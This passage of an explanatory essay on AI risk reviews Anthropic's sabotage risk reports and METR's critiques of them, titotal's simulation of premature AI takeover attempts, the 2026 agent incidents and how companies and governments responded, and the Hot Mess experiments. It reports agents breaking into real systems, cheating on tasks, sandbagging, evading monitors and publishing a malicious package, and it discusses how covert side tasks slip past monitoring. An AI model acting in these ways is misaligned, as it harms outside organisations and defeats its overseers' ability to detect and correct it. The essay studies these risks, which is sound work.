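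There is some evidence that agents expose themselves. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found that the leading agents of the time often triggered decoys and left warning signs when they faced defences. They also got different results when they repeated the same attack. Haigh expects attacks by the newer models to be detectable too, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, but he adds that this helps only if defenders react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 15 hours, so an attack at that speed could finish over a weekend before anyone read the alert.

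Exposure also affects attackers differently. Losing accounts to a ban is probably a small loss for a state-sponsored group, but a misaligned agent trying to escape its developer's control might get only one attempt before the developer shut it down. The company whose model the attackers used in 2025 could watch what they did with it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot watch an attacker who runs it on private computers. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months on its cyber tests, and Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra results during 2027.

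## Unreliability as a safety argument: Anthropic's risk reports

The attackers of 2025 used Claude as a tool, but Anthropic has also published reports on whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. In the first report, finalised in October 2025, it relied heavily on evidence that the model was too unreliable to succeed. By April 2026 it relied mainly on evidence that its newest model would not attempt such harm and on its ability to stop the model if it did. In August it raised its rating of the risk.

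### How an inability argument works

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it would not attempt harm, because safeguards would stop it, or because it could not succeed. The third is an inability argument. Inability protects people however often the model attempts harm. It is also easier to test than the alternatives, because developers can give a model a hard task and see whether it fails, but they cannot yet determine its goals by inspecting it.

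However, a record of failures supports the safety argument only if the developer has worked out which tasks the harmful plan would require and tested the model on tasks that are no harder. The tests must give the model good tools and as many tries as a real attempt would allow, so that they show the best it can do. The gap between that performance and what the plan requires must also be wide enough to last until the next assessment.

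### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that a misaligned model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It focused on use inside Anthropic and major governments, where a model would have the most useful access, and excluded deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. The report made three main claims.

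1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
2. On complex tasks it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when a prompt tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

The evidence for unreliability came from published test results, informal use inside the company and experience with earlier models. Opus 4 often made clear errors on longer tasks even in small software projects, where Anthropic had tried hardest to get good performance from it. It sometimes got two-digit arithmetic wrong, called software functions that did not exist, and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. Earlier models had also been consistently unreliable in both tests and ordinary use.

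Unreliability supported the conclusion in three ways. A plan with many steps would probably break down, as in the buffer argument. Failed attempts would be visible, so Anthropic expected to notice a general tendency towards sabotage and respond to it. A model that made so many mistakes also could not keep up a complicated deception. Anthropic therefore thought that fairly simple monitoring and tests of the model's goals were enough.

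The last point makes the whole case depend on unreliability. Capability limits, tests of the model's goals and monitoring are not independent safeguards, because a model reliable enough to complete a long plan would probably also be better at misleading the tests and the monitors. Three independent safeguards that each had a one-in-ten chance of failing to prevent harm would all fail together one time in a thousand, but these three would probably do so more often. Anthropic acknowledged that substantially weakening any one of the main supports for its case could substantially increase the risk.

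It also acknowledged that its evidence was less reassuring about harm that a single action could cause. It was least able to rule out a model leaking confidential information to damage Anthropic, although it considered such a leak far removed from a catastrophe.

The argument covered Opus 4 and the similar Opus 4.1, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had already released when it finalised the report. Anthropic also expected that models in the fairly near future might be able to subvert many of its tests on purpose.

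### What METR accepted and disputed

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft and some unpublished evidence. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was very low and that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks. It mostly agreed with the claims about deception and goals.

The review was not completely independent. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and let Anthropic check the text before publication, though it says that Anthropic changed nothing. METR's questions still improved the evidence. Anthropic had first said that its training put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and it revised parts of the report. Such pressure could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its written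 reasoning.

METR's objections about reliability were mostly minor, but they show how hard it is to establish what a model cannot do. Anthropic had counted the model's vulnerability to malicious instructions as evidence of unreliability, but METR thought it was barely evidence. METR also thought that an expensive scaffold, such as one that took a vote over 1,000 attempts, might make Opus 4 reliable on many software tasks that take an hour. Voting had a similar effect in the million-step puzzle. METR did not think this would make Opus 4 dangerous, because of the expense and because sabotage would require far more than reliable work on hour-long tasks.

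More significantly, METR objected that Anthropic had not explained how it decided which harmful actions were complex. Existing systems might be able to sabotage safety research or corrupt the training data of later models if the company took no precautions. METR could not tell how much of the difficulty came from the tasks themselves and how much from Anthropic's security. It also recommended developing tests that could establish an upper limit for models able to complete tasks of tens or hundreds of hours.

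### How the claim shrank

Anthropic made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on that model and in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered several kinds of catastrophic risk. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, followed in April. The August report also considered a more capable, unreleased model, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, compares the August ratings with the earlier ones.

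| Report | Model | Evidence on the limits of its ability | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Unreliable on complex tasks beyond tens of minutes | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not fully reliable on many tasks that take a specialist hours | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Not fully reliable on many tasks that take a specialist hours or days | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
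| August 2026 | Several, including the unreleased Model 2 | Too capable for the best task-based tests to measure | Low |

The limit for Opus 4 refers to the time the agent spent working, while the limits for the later models refer to the time a human specialist would need.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic no longer claimed that the model became unreliable after tens of minutes. The model still made mistakes with dates, ignored available tools and accidentally deleted files. Anthropic used these errors to support a narrower claim, calling them "indirect but non-negligible evidence" that the model could not hide a dangerous goal through a large number of tests and monitored conversations.

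Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 had a limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans, but had few good tests left to show this. The model did so well on most automated tests of AI research that they no longer provided useful evidence. In one test, a new scaffold let it achieve a 427-fold speedup on a program, more than double its result with the standard setup. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. METR had warned about this sort of hidden ability in its review of Opus 4.

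Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 participants believed that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They reported that it struggled to manage ambiguous week-long tasks, revise its work when given new information, and keep track of large codebases. Anthropic described the resulting case as more tenuous than for any previous model.

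METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but calls the evidence for an upper limit on its abilities very limited. Five of the 16 employees first answered differently, with three saying that such a replacement was likely within three months and two that it was already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, which METR thought might have put pressure on them. METR was also uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It wanted Anthropic to predict which long tasks the model would fail, so that a test could prove the prediction wrong.

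METR reviewed two versions of the report and advises readers to use its review of the 11 February version, the one Anthropic first submitted (METR, 2026). In both reviews, METR says it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but a developer cannot have such evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

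Anthropic dropped most of its remaining inability argument in April. It wrote that Mythos Preview might be able to perform every task in Anthropic's harmful scenarios if it had enough computing power, no monitoring, and chances to fail and try again. Anthropic still argued that the model could not do these things covertly and without practice, which amounts to arguing that the model lacked the reliability for sabotage rather than the capability.

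The August report shows that little room was left for arguments based on task performance. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction.

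### What carries the weight instead

In April, Anthropic separately assessed whether Mythos Preview would attempt harm and whether monitoring and security would stop it. For the first question, it used simulations, internal trial use, monitoring of training and experience with earlier models. It described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, but said the model sometimes took worrying actions to get around an obstacle.

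Some of those actions had surprised the company. Anthropic admitted that it did not know how much risk the model posed when employees first used it internally. The most concerning behaviour in early use appeared during complicated real work, not in Anthropic's tests. The company changed the training in response and saw improvement in later versions, but the episode is evidence that its tests can miss misaligned behaviour.

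METR had raised a similar concern about Opus 4.6, that it might have recognised the tests of its goals as artificial and behaved differently in them. METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for its predecessor, although METR had tested the two models with different equipment and checks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has questioned how much Anthropic's assessment could show about Mythos Preview. It does not conclude that the model was dangerous, because it considers models at that level unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case.

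A later incident casts more doubt on the claim that models would not try. Anthropic reports that during a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish a malicious software package on the real internet. The model wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, although it had clear evidence that it was not.

Tests of behaviour also have a statistical limit. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or about 3,000 cases in a million tasks. Most of those cases would probably do little damage, but a developer that relies on its model not trying to do harm has to consider the worst of them.

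### Could a model fail on purpose?

A misaligned model might deliberately fail tests so that its developer underestimates its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. This would undermine an inability argument, because a model that fails a test may be hiding the ability being tested.

Anthropic considered sandbagging very unlikely to explain the unreliability of Opus 4, for three reasons.

1. It had trained the model intensively to perform reliably, so deliberate failure would have been difficult to keep up.
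2. Failure would defeat most purposes a misaligned model might have. Unreliability led Anthropic to use Opus 4 less widely and to give it less access.
3. Opus 4 fitted a gradual trend. If it was faking, models must have gone quickly from being truly unreliable to being reliable and able to pretend otherwise.

METR disputed the first two. Anthropic had not described the training in enough detail, and if it consisted mainly of short tasks, the model could still underperform on long ones. METR also thought that a misaligned model could benefit from looking weak. It might mislead researchers about how fast AI was improving, or wait for a better opportunity or a more powerful successor.

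The gradual trend is Anthropic's best answer, because it does not depend on guesses about what a misaligned model would want. The many mundane errors also support it, since a model that wanted to look incapable of sabotage would have little reason to get simple sums wrong for its users. But a trend is reassuring only while each model resembles the last. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been of their predecessors, so it gave less weight to arguments from continuity.

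Anthropic has also become less confident in its results on the tests that matter most. For Opus 4.6, it thought sandbagging unlikely in mathematics and programming, where it had trained the model to do well, but harder to rule out in tests of sabotage. With Mythos Preview, it also tested a version trained to comply with harmful requests, to check whether the model was holding back because it objected to the task. That version did slightly worse on the main test of covert ability, so objections probably did not explain the low scores. Anthropic could not rule out other motives, because the model could probably tell that it was being tested.

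Developers can look for signs of sandbagging. Anthropic said it would have reason to investigate if a model's scores on risky tasks peaked early in training and then fell without a harmless explanation. METR recommended predicting a model's performance in advance, so that an unexpectedly low score would stand out. Neither method would work well against a model that underperformed slightly and consistently.

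### Rare successes

An average failure rate is also little guide to what happens if a model succeeds once. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its assigned work. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that a model with this level of skill and a real hidden goal would be overwhelmingly likely to be caught. That is convincing if the goal requires many covert acts, but an 18% success rate is not reassuring if one act is enough. Anthropic told METR that problems with the method had probably made the 18% figure too high.

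Anthropic's answer is that a handful of clear failures would be enough for it to withdraw the model, change it or watch it more closely. How good this answer is depends on the same two chances as with exposed cyberattacks: that an attempt succeeds (s) and that the developer notices a failed one (d). If the model can keep trying until it succeeds or is caught, instead of stopping after five attempts, the chance that it succeeds first is:

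**s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × d)**

| Success rate per attempt (s) | Developer notices 10% of failures | Developer notices half of failures | Developer notices every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 18% | 69% | 31% | 18% |
| 60% | 94% | 75% | 60% |

These figures are illustrative and do not estimate the risk from any particular model. Noticing half of the failures is enough to keep the risk small when a model is very unreliable, but a model that succeeds 18% of the time has an 18% chance of succeeding on its first attempt, even if every failure would be noticed. For models more reliable than that, a developer must be able to interrupt attempts before they finish or have good reason to believe that the model will not make them. METR recommended that Anthropic expand its automatic monitoring of its coding agent from about 10% of use to nearly all of it, which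 would raise d and might also let Anthropic catch more attempts early.

Anthropic has tried to test whether a model could misbehave rarely enough that testing would miss it, but often enough that it would happen at least once in wider use. Opus 4 did extremely poorly in the conditions most like real deployment. Opus 4.6 also scored low, but Anthropic did not trust the result because it believed it had not brought out the model's full ability.

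### Short harmful acts

The longest task a model can finish is a poor guide to harm that takes only a few steps. Anthropic partly addresses this by rating each harmful scenario on how often the model would need to misbehave and how difficult the hardest action would be.

For example, a model could hold back safety research by deliberately doing it badly. Each act would be simple, but a catastrophe would probably require very many of them. Anthropic argues that only a model with a stable goal would behave this way in so many separate conversations, and that its tests would probably have revealed such a goal. Copying the model to an outside computer and keeping it running there would take fewer but harder actions. In that case Anthropic relied partly on the model's limited skill, expecting Opus 4.6 to fail visibly much more often than it succeeded.

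This reasoning is weakest for acts that are both rare and simple. None of the eight scenarios in the February report is both low-frequency and low-difficulty, and the pilot report's scenario of leaking company secrets is no longer included. Whether such acts are possible depends mostly on what the model can access. A single command can do great damage if the surrounding system allows it, which is why METR asked how Anthropic had judged the difficulty. Restricting access can make a simple act difficult, but the protection then comes from security rather than from the model's inability.

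Unreliability also makes some short harmful acts more likely, because many of them are accidents. In February, Anthropic's definition of the threat included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but in April it explicitly excluded "honest mistakes" from the assessment. Opus 4.6's accidental file deletions therefore counted in favour of its safety, as a sign that it was too error-prone to hide a dangerous goal, even though they harmed the people who needed the files.

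## Whether unreliable AIs would give early warning: a simulation and the events of 2026

Anthropic expected a model with a tendency towards sabotage to fail visibly, which would let the company respond before an attempt succeeded. Some people similarly hope that if flawed AIs tried to seize power and failed, the failures would warn governments, which could then restrict AI before a more capable system succeeded. A simple simulation from 2024 supports this hope. The agent incidents of 2026 were far smaller than takeover attempts, but they show how companies and governments react when AI systems visibly go beyond what people allowed.

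### Why the most overconfident AI would act first

*The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), names the idea after a character in an online-game video who charges at monsters while his team is still planning and gets the whole team killed.

1. An AI that wants to take over has to decide when it is strong enough. The answer depends on how people would react and on engineering that the AI cannot test without risking exposure, so even a competent AI could be years out.
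2. It cannot wait forever. Its developer might shut it down, or a rival AI with different goals might act first.
3. If many AIs face this choice, the first to act will be the one that most underestimates what it needs.
4. That AI will probably fail, and its failure will alert people to the others.

titotal stressed that all of this is speculation about technology that does not exist yet.

### The simulation

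Suppose 1,000 misaligned AIs exist at the same time and plot in secret. Each needs 10 years to gather the resources for an 80% chance of winning, but none of them knows this. Instead, each AI guesses how long it needs and acts once that time has passed. The guesses follow a normal distribution with an average of 10 years and a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of them lie between 8 and 12 years.

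In one typical run, the earliest guess was about 3 years. When titotal repeated the simulation many times, the first attempt most often came at about 3.8 years, and it never came close to 10 years.

The result can also be worked out without a simulation. If F(t) is the chance that a single AI guesses less than t years, and there are n AIs, then:

**Chance that no AI has acted by year t = (1 − F(t))ⁿ**

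A single AI has about a 0.07% chance of guessing less than 3.6 years. With 1,000 AIs, the chance that none of them guesses that low is about one half. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of AIs.

| Number of AIs | Median time of the first attempt | Chance that no AI acts before year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 years | 50% |
| 3 | 8.4 years | 12.5% |
| 10 | 7.0 years | 0.1% |
| 100 | 5.1 years | Practically zero |
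| 1,000 | 3.6 years | Practically zero |

The average AI is equally accurate in every row. The first attempt comes earlier with more AIs because each one adds another chance of a very low guess, and the lowest guess determines when the first attempt happens.

With 10 AIs, titotal found that the first attempt most often came at 7.5 years, while an exact calculation gives 7.2. With three AIs, titotal saw a decent chance that the first attempt would be on time and an equal chance that it would be four or more years early, but the calculated probabilities are 12.5% and about 7%.

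The spread of the guesses matters as much as the number of AIs. If the standard deviation were half a year, the first of 1,000 AIs would typically act at about 8.4 years, and its attempt would be much more dangerous. The argument therefore works only if AIs are bad at judging their own chances. In the Princeton tests, agents had become better at estimating their overall success rate but were still poor at telling which tasks they had failed. Rating one's own answers is much easier than predicting the outcome of a fight with humanity, so this is only weak evidence that the spread will shrink.

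The simulation also assumes that an early attempt fails, which is plausible for an AI that acts after about a third of the time it needs. But the simulation does not model how the chance of winning grows with time, so it cannot be used to estimate how dangerous an attempt at 7 or 8 years would be.

Because companies release AIs one after another, titotal made a second version of the simulation in which new models appear over five years, the time they need falls from 10 years to 1, and the standard deviation of their guesses falls from 3 years to 1. In 10,000 runs, the median first attempt came after 1.7 years, from an AI that was 7.6 years too early. The weaker AIs were released first and were also the worst forecasters.

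### When the argument fails

The head start disappears if AI improves quickly and even the lowest early guesses of the time needed are long. titotal showed this by spreading the releases over 50 years, during which the time needed fell from 100 years to 1 and the standard deviation of the guesses fell from 10 years to 0.1. An AI built in the first year would wait about 70 years even if its guess were three standard deviations too low, whereas one built in year 50 would be ready in year 51. The capable AI therefore acts first and is well prepared. When titotal cut the starting requirement to 70 years, the same error led an early AI to act after about 40 years, so the first attempt was again premature.

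A sudden jump in ability would have a similar effect, because an AI could go from harmless to unbeatable before any flawed one had tried. titotal thinks such a jump is very unlikely and adds that weaker AIs might still fail visibly before it.

The argument is also weaker when there are few AIs, and many similar AIs may behave like a few. The formula assumes that each AI makes its own mistakes, but copies of one model, or models with similar training, would probably make similar ones. If 90% of the variance in the guesses came from an error that all 1,000 AIs shared, the first attempt would come at about year 8 on average, with about a 14% chance that no AI acted before year 10. Three independent AIs would give roughly the same result. This may be the most serious weakness in the simulation, because a few companies run very many copies of a few leading models.

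Very cautious AIs would also wait longer. For the first of 1,000 AIs to act on time in a typical run, their average guess would have to be about 16.4 years, over six years more than they need. titotal doubts that every AI would be so careful. An AI that valued victory enough might gamble on a tiny chance, especially if it expected a newer model to replace it soon. But an AI that expected its successor to share its goals would have little reason to hurry, which fits METR's earlier point about models that wait.

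Finally, the AIs might cooperate and restrain the most reckless among them. titotal thinks that thousands of very different AIs would struggle to trust one another, and that a conspiracy might be easier to detect. This argument is less convincing if the AIs are copies of the same model.

### Reasons to expect no warning

The older view, associated especially with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that there would be no useful warning. A misaligned AI would behave well while weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or retrain it, and would turn against them only when sure to win. This fits a single AI with stable goals and good judgement better than it fits present systems, since companies replace models every few months and a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another. A model that expected its developer to change its goals might make a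 clumsy attempt to win before that happened.

Some people on AI safety forums have made an objection that does not depend on a single AI or a sudden jump. They argue that AIs could gradually get better at taking over, at deceiving people, and at judging whether a takeover would work. If they learned to deceive and judge well before they were able to take over, no AI would try until it could win. They compare this to a mutiny, in which sailors keep quiet until they have enough support to seize the ship, so the captain may get no warning even though discontent grew slowly.

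In the simulation, this objection means that the spread of guesses will be narrow by the time an AI can win. That is reasonable for the best AIs, but titotal's argument concerns the worst forecaster, and one overconfident AI would be enough to give a warning. A very weak AI's takeover attempt, however, might look so foolish that nobody would recognise it as one. The same objectors expect smaller warnings, such as an AI lying to its user or embezzling money, but think these will make people only moderately more careful.

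Clumsy failures might also make people complacent. titotal accepts that one laughable attack could do this, but doubts that people would stay relaxed through a series of increasingly serious ones. The essay's historical examples are the attacks of 11 September 2001, which led to decades of airport checks, and the Chernobyl disaster, which held back nuclear power. Both were sudden and killed people, so they are little evidence of how people respond to mild incidents.

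titotal expects other kinds of warning too. Criminals who overestimate an AI would fail in public, and more people want to rob a company than to rule the world, so lesser crimes would come first. A well-meaning AI could also cause a disaster by mistake, and the public might not care whether the cause was malice or error.

### How the AI companies responded in 2026

None of the incidents of 2026 was an attempt at takeover. In security tests, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, and in another test a Claude model sent the police a false homicide tip. In October, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the break-ins "early warning shots" (The Indian Express, *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'*, 2026). He said the incidents had been fairly minor because the systems were not yet very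 powerful, and that similar incidents could be major within a few years.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, stayed on hold when the pause ended in August. Smaller runs and most other research continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* lists the new precautions, including isolating untrusted code, restricting network access and monitoring more of what models do.

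Despite these measures, a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after barring internet access during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

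OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly on tests of safety and alignment, including honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model kept to what users had authorised and how it reported its own work. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. That model completed AISI's hardest simulated cyberattack in all twelve runs, so the cancelled release did little to slow the growth of dangerous abilities.

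Anthropic also paused some of its training, as Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. On 30 November it announced a longer delay. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the company moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and that smaller research runs are continuing.

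The November delay is weak evidence that warning shots prompt action, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted it. He wanted more time to make the next model secure and aligned. Likewise, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing progress and citing the prospect of AI automating AI research. People who already feared future systems had reasons to act without any incident, although the incidents may have helped them persuade others.

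The security measures lasted longer than the pauses. Each of OpenAI's pauses ended within weeks, but the company made the ban on internet access a condition of resuming training.

### How governments responded

The heads of the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). They were asking for more than they could do alone, but the US government did not make a slower pace compulsory. President Trump resisted calls to slow AI because he considers the technology vital to national interests, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

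On 29 September, his administration and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Under the accord, the companies promise internal controls to stop models from gaining unintended access to computer systems, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. Nothing in the accord enforces these promises, which Trump called "morally binding" (Baker Botts, 2026, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*).

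The accord has survived so far, but most of its work is still to come. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" in October to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says it must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or around the beginning of February.

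The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has legal powers that the accord lacks. It opened an inquiry in the summer and sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wanted marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards, and planned to question the companies' top executives. The inquiry could lead to penalties for a company that misled its customers, but consumer law is not well suited to deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train.

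The European Commission's AI Office has also asked both companies for information about the incidents, according to Liu's *Google's chief scientist warns* (2026, in Chinese). Under the EU's AI Act, it could fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue for serious failings.

Congress had passed no new law by early December. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reposted Axios article, reports no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks between Amodei's first and second calls for a slower pace. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block training runs and releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", the same charge LeCun made after the 2025 espionage campaign. Sacks argues that large companies can afford the fixed costs of such rules and small ones cannot.

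### What the year says about warning shots

The 2026 incidents cannot settle whether a failed takeover attempt would come before a successful one, because none of them involved an AI trying to take over. They are better evidence about whether people would notice smaller warnings and act on them.

Liu reports that Anthropic did not notice the break-ins by its own models until it looked back through records of old tests. OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that would have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this. titotal's argument assumes that failed attacks are visible,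 but small ones would be visible only if developers monitored their agents much more thoroughly.

Complacency does not explain the weak political response very well. In a poll that CBS News cites, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The companies' leaders were also asking for rules. The obstacles were the president's view of the national interest and officials' suspicion of the companies' motives, and another incident of the same size would not necessarily remove either. A lethal incident might still have the effect that titotal expects. Eleven weeks is also a short time for Congress to write a law.

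Under the invented figures in the model of expected harm, with use held steady, warnings would have to lead people to cut the number of deliberate attempts, or their chance of success, by about three quarters to cancel the extra harm from more reliable agents. Barring agents from the internet during training probably makes it much harder for them to harm outsiders at that stage, but it does nothing about the agents that customers use, many of which need the internet to do their work.

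## Random errors or wrong goals: the Hot Mess experiments

Warnings and restrictions aimed at deliberate harm matter more if AI agents are likely to attempt it. That depends on whether agents mostly fail through random mistakes or by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues tried to measure which kind of failure dominates. They found that the longer a model works, the more its errors vary from one attempt to the next, and inferred that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. The finding is fairly solid, but it is weak evidence for that inference.

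### The hot mess theory

The idea goes back to an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher who later worked on the study. Arguments that a superintelligent AI would take over the world usually assume that it would direct all its actions towards one goal. Sohl-Dickstein doubted this because humans are the smartest animals but still "a hot mess of inconsistent, self-undermining, irrational behavior".

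He tested the idea with a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single goal explains their behaviour. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is thin evidence, and it may only show that smarter entities have more goals. A company, for example, has far more projects than an ant. A muddled superintelligence would not necessarily be safe either. A reply in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that humans sabotage themselves and still control the earth.

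### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues replaced these impressions with a measurement from statistics, which splits a model's error into two parts:

**Error = bias² + variance**

Bias is the part that stays the same whenever the model repeats a task, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from attempt to attempt. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

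**Error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)**

In the earlier example, two agents each complete 60% of a set of pass-or-fail tasks. Model A always fails the same tasks, while Model B fails at random. If a model passes a task with probability p, its squared bias on that task is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p).

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 40% | 40% |
| Squared bias, averaged over tasks | 0.40 | 0.16 |
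| Variance, averaged over tasks | 0 | 0.24 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 60% |

Model B scores 60% rather than 100% because its average result on every task falls short of a pass, and the formula counts that shortfall as bias. The Princeton consistency score would also differ between the two models, but steady success raises it, whereas error-incoherence concerns only the failures.

On a single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence always equals the model's success rate. A model that fails one attempt in a hundred therefore has an error-incoherence of 99%, so almost any rare failure counts as random under this measure, whatever caused it.

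### The experiments

| Test | What the model does | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | The right option |
| MMLU | Answers general knowledge questions | The right option |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes real bugs in software projects | Code that passes the project's tests |
| Safety questions | Answers questions about itself, such as whether it would let people disconnect it | The answer a safe model should give |
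| Synthetic optimizer | Predicts steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function | Reaching the lowest point |

The study covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. Hägele and colleagues measured variance by giving each model at least 30 attempts at each question, rather than training it many times, as statisticians usually do. On GPQA and MMLU, they also changed the example questions that came before the real one. On SWE-bench, each model tried to fix 500 bugs 30 times each, or 15,000 runs per model.

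The researchers asked the leading models to give a probability for each option in the multiple-choice tests, so that an unsure model could indicate uncertainty instead of guessing. Some of the safety questions were open-ended and had no single correct answer. Bias had no clear meaning for those questions, so the researchers measured only how much the answers varied.

For the synthetic test, the researchers trained small neural networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a function. Each network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. The researchers wanted to know whether a network learns the right goal before it learns to reach it reliably. Because they had turned off randomness in the output, variance in this test describes how the end points differ between starting points, not how results differ when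 a model repeats the same task.

### What they found

Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. With few exceptions, this held for every model and type of task. For example, on a safety question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so difficulty might explain the pattern. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, considers the result trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes count as variance. But if difficulty simply made every attempt more likely to fail, error-incoherence on a pass-or-fail test would decrease. Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, and the longer attempts had much more variable errors than the shorter ones despite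 similar accuracy. Length could still be a symptom of something else, because an unsure model may both reason for longer and settle on different answers.

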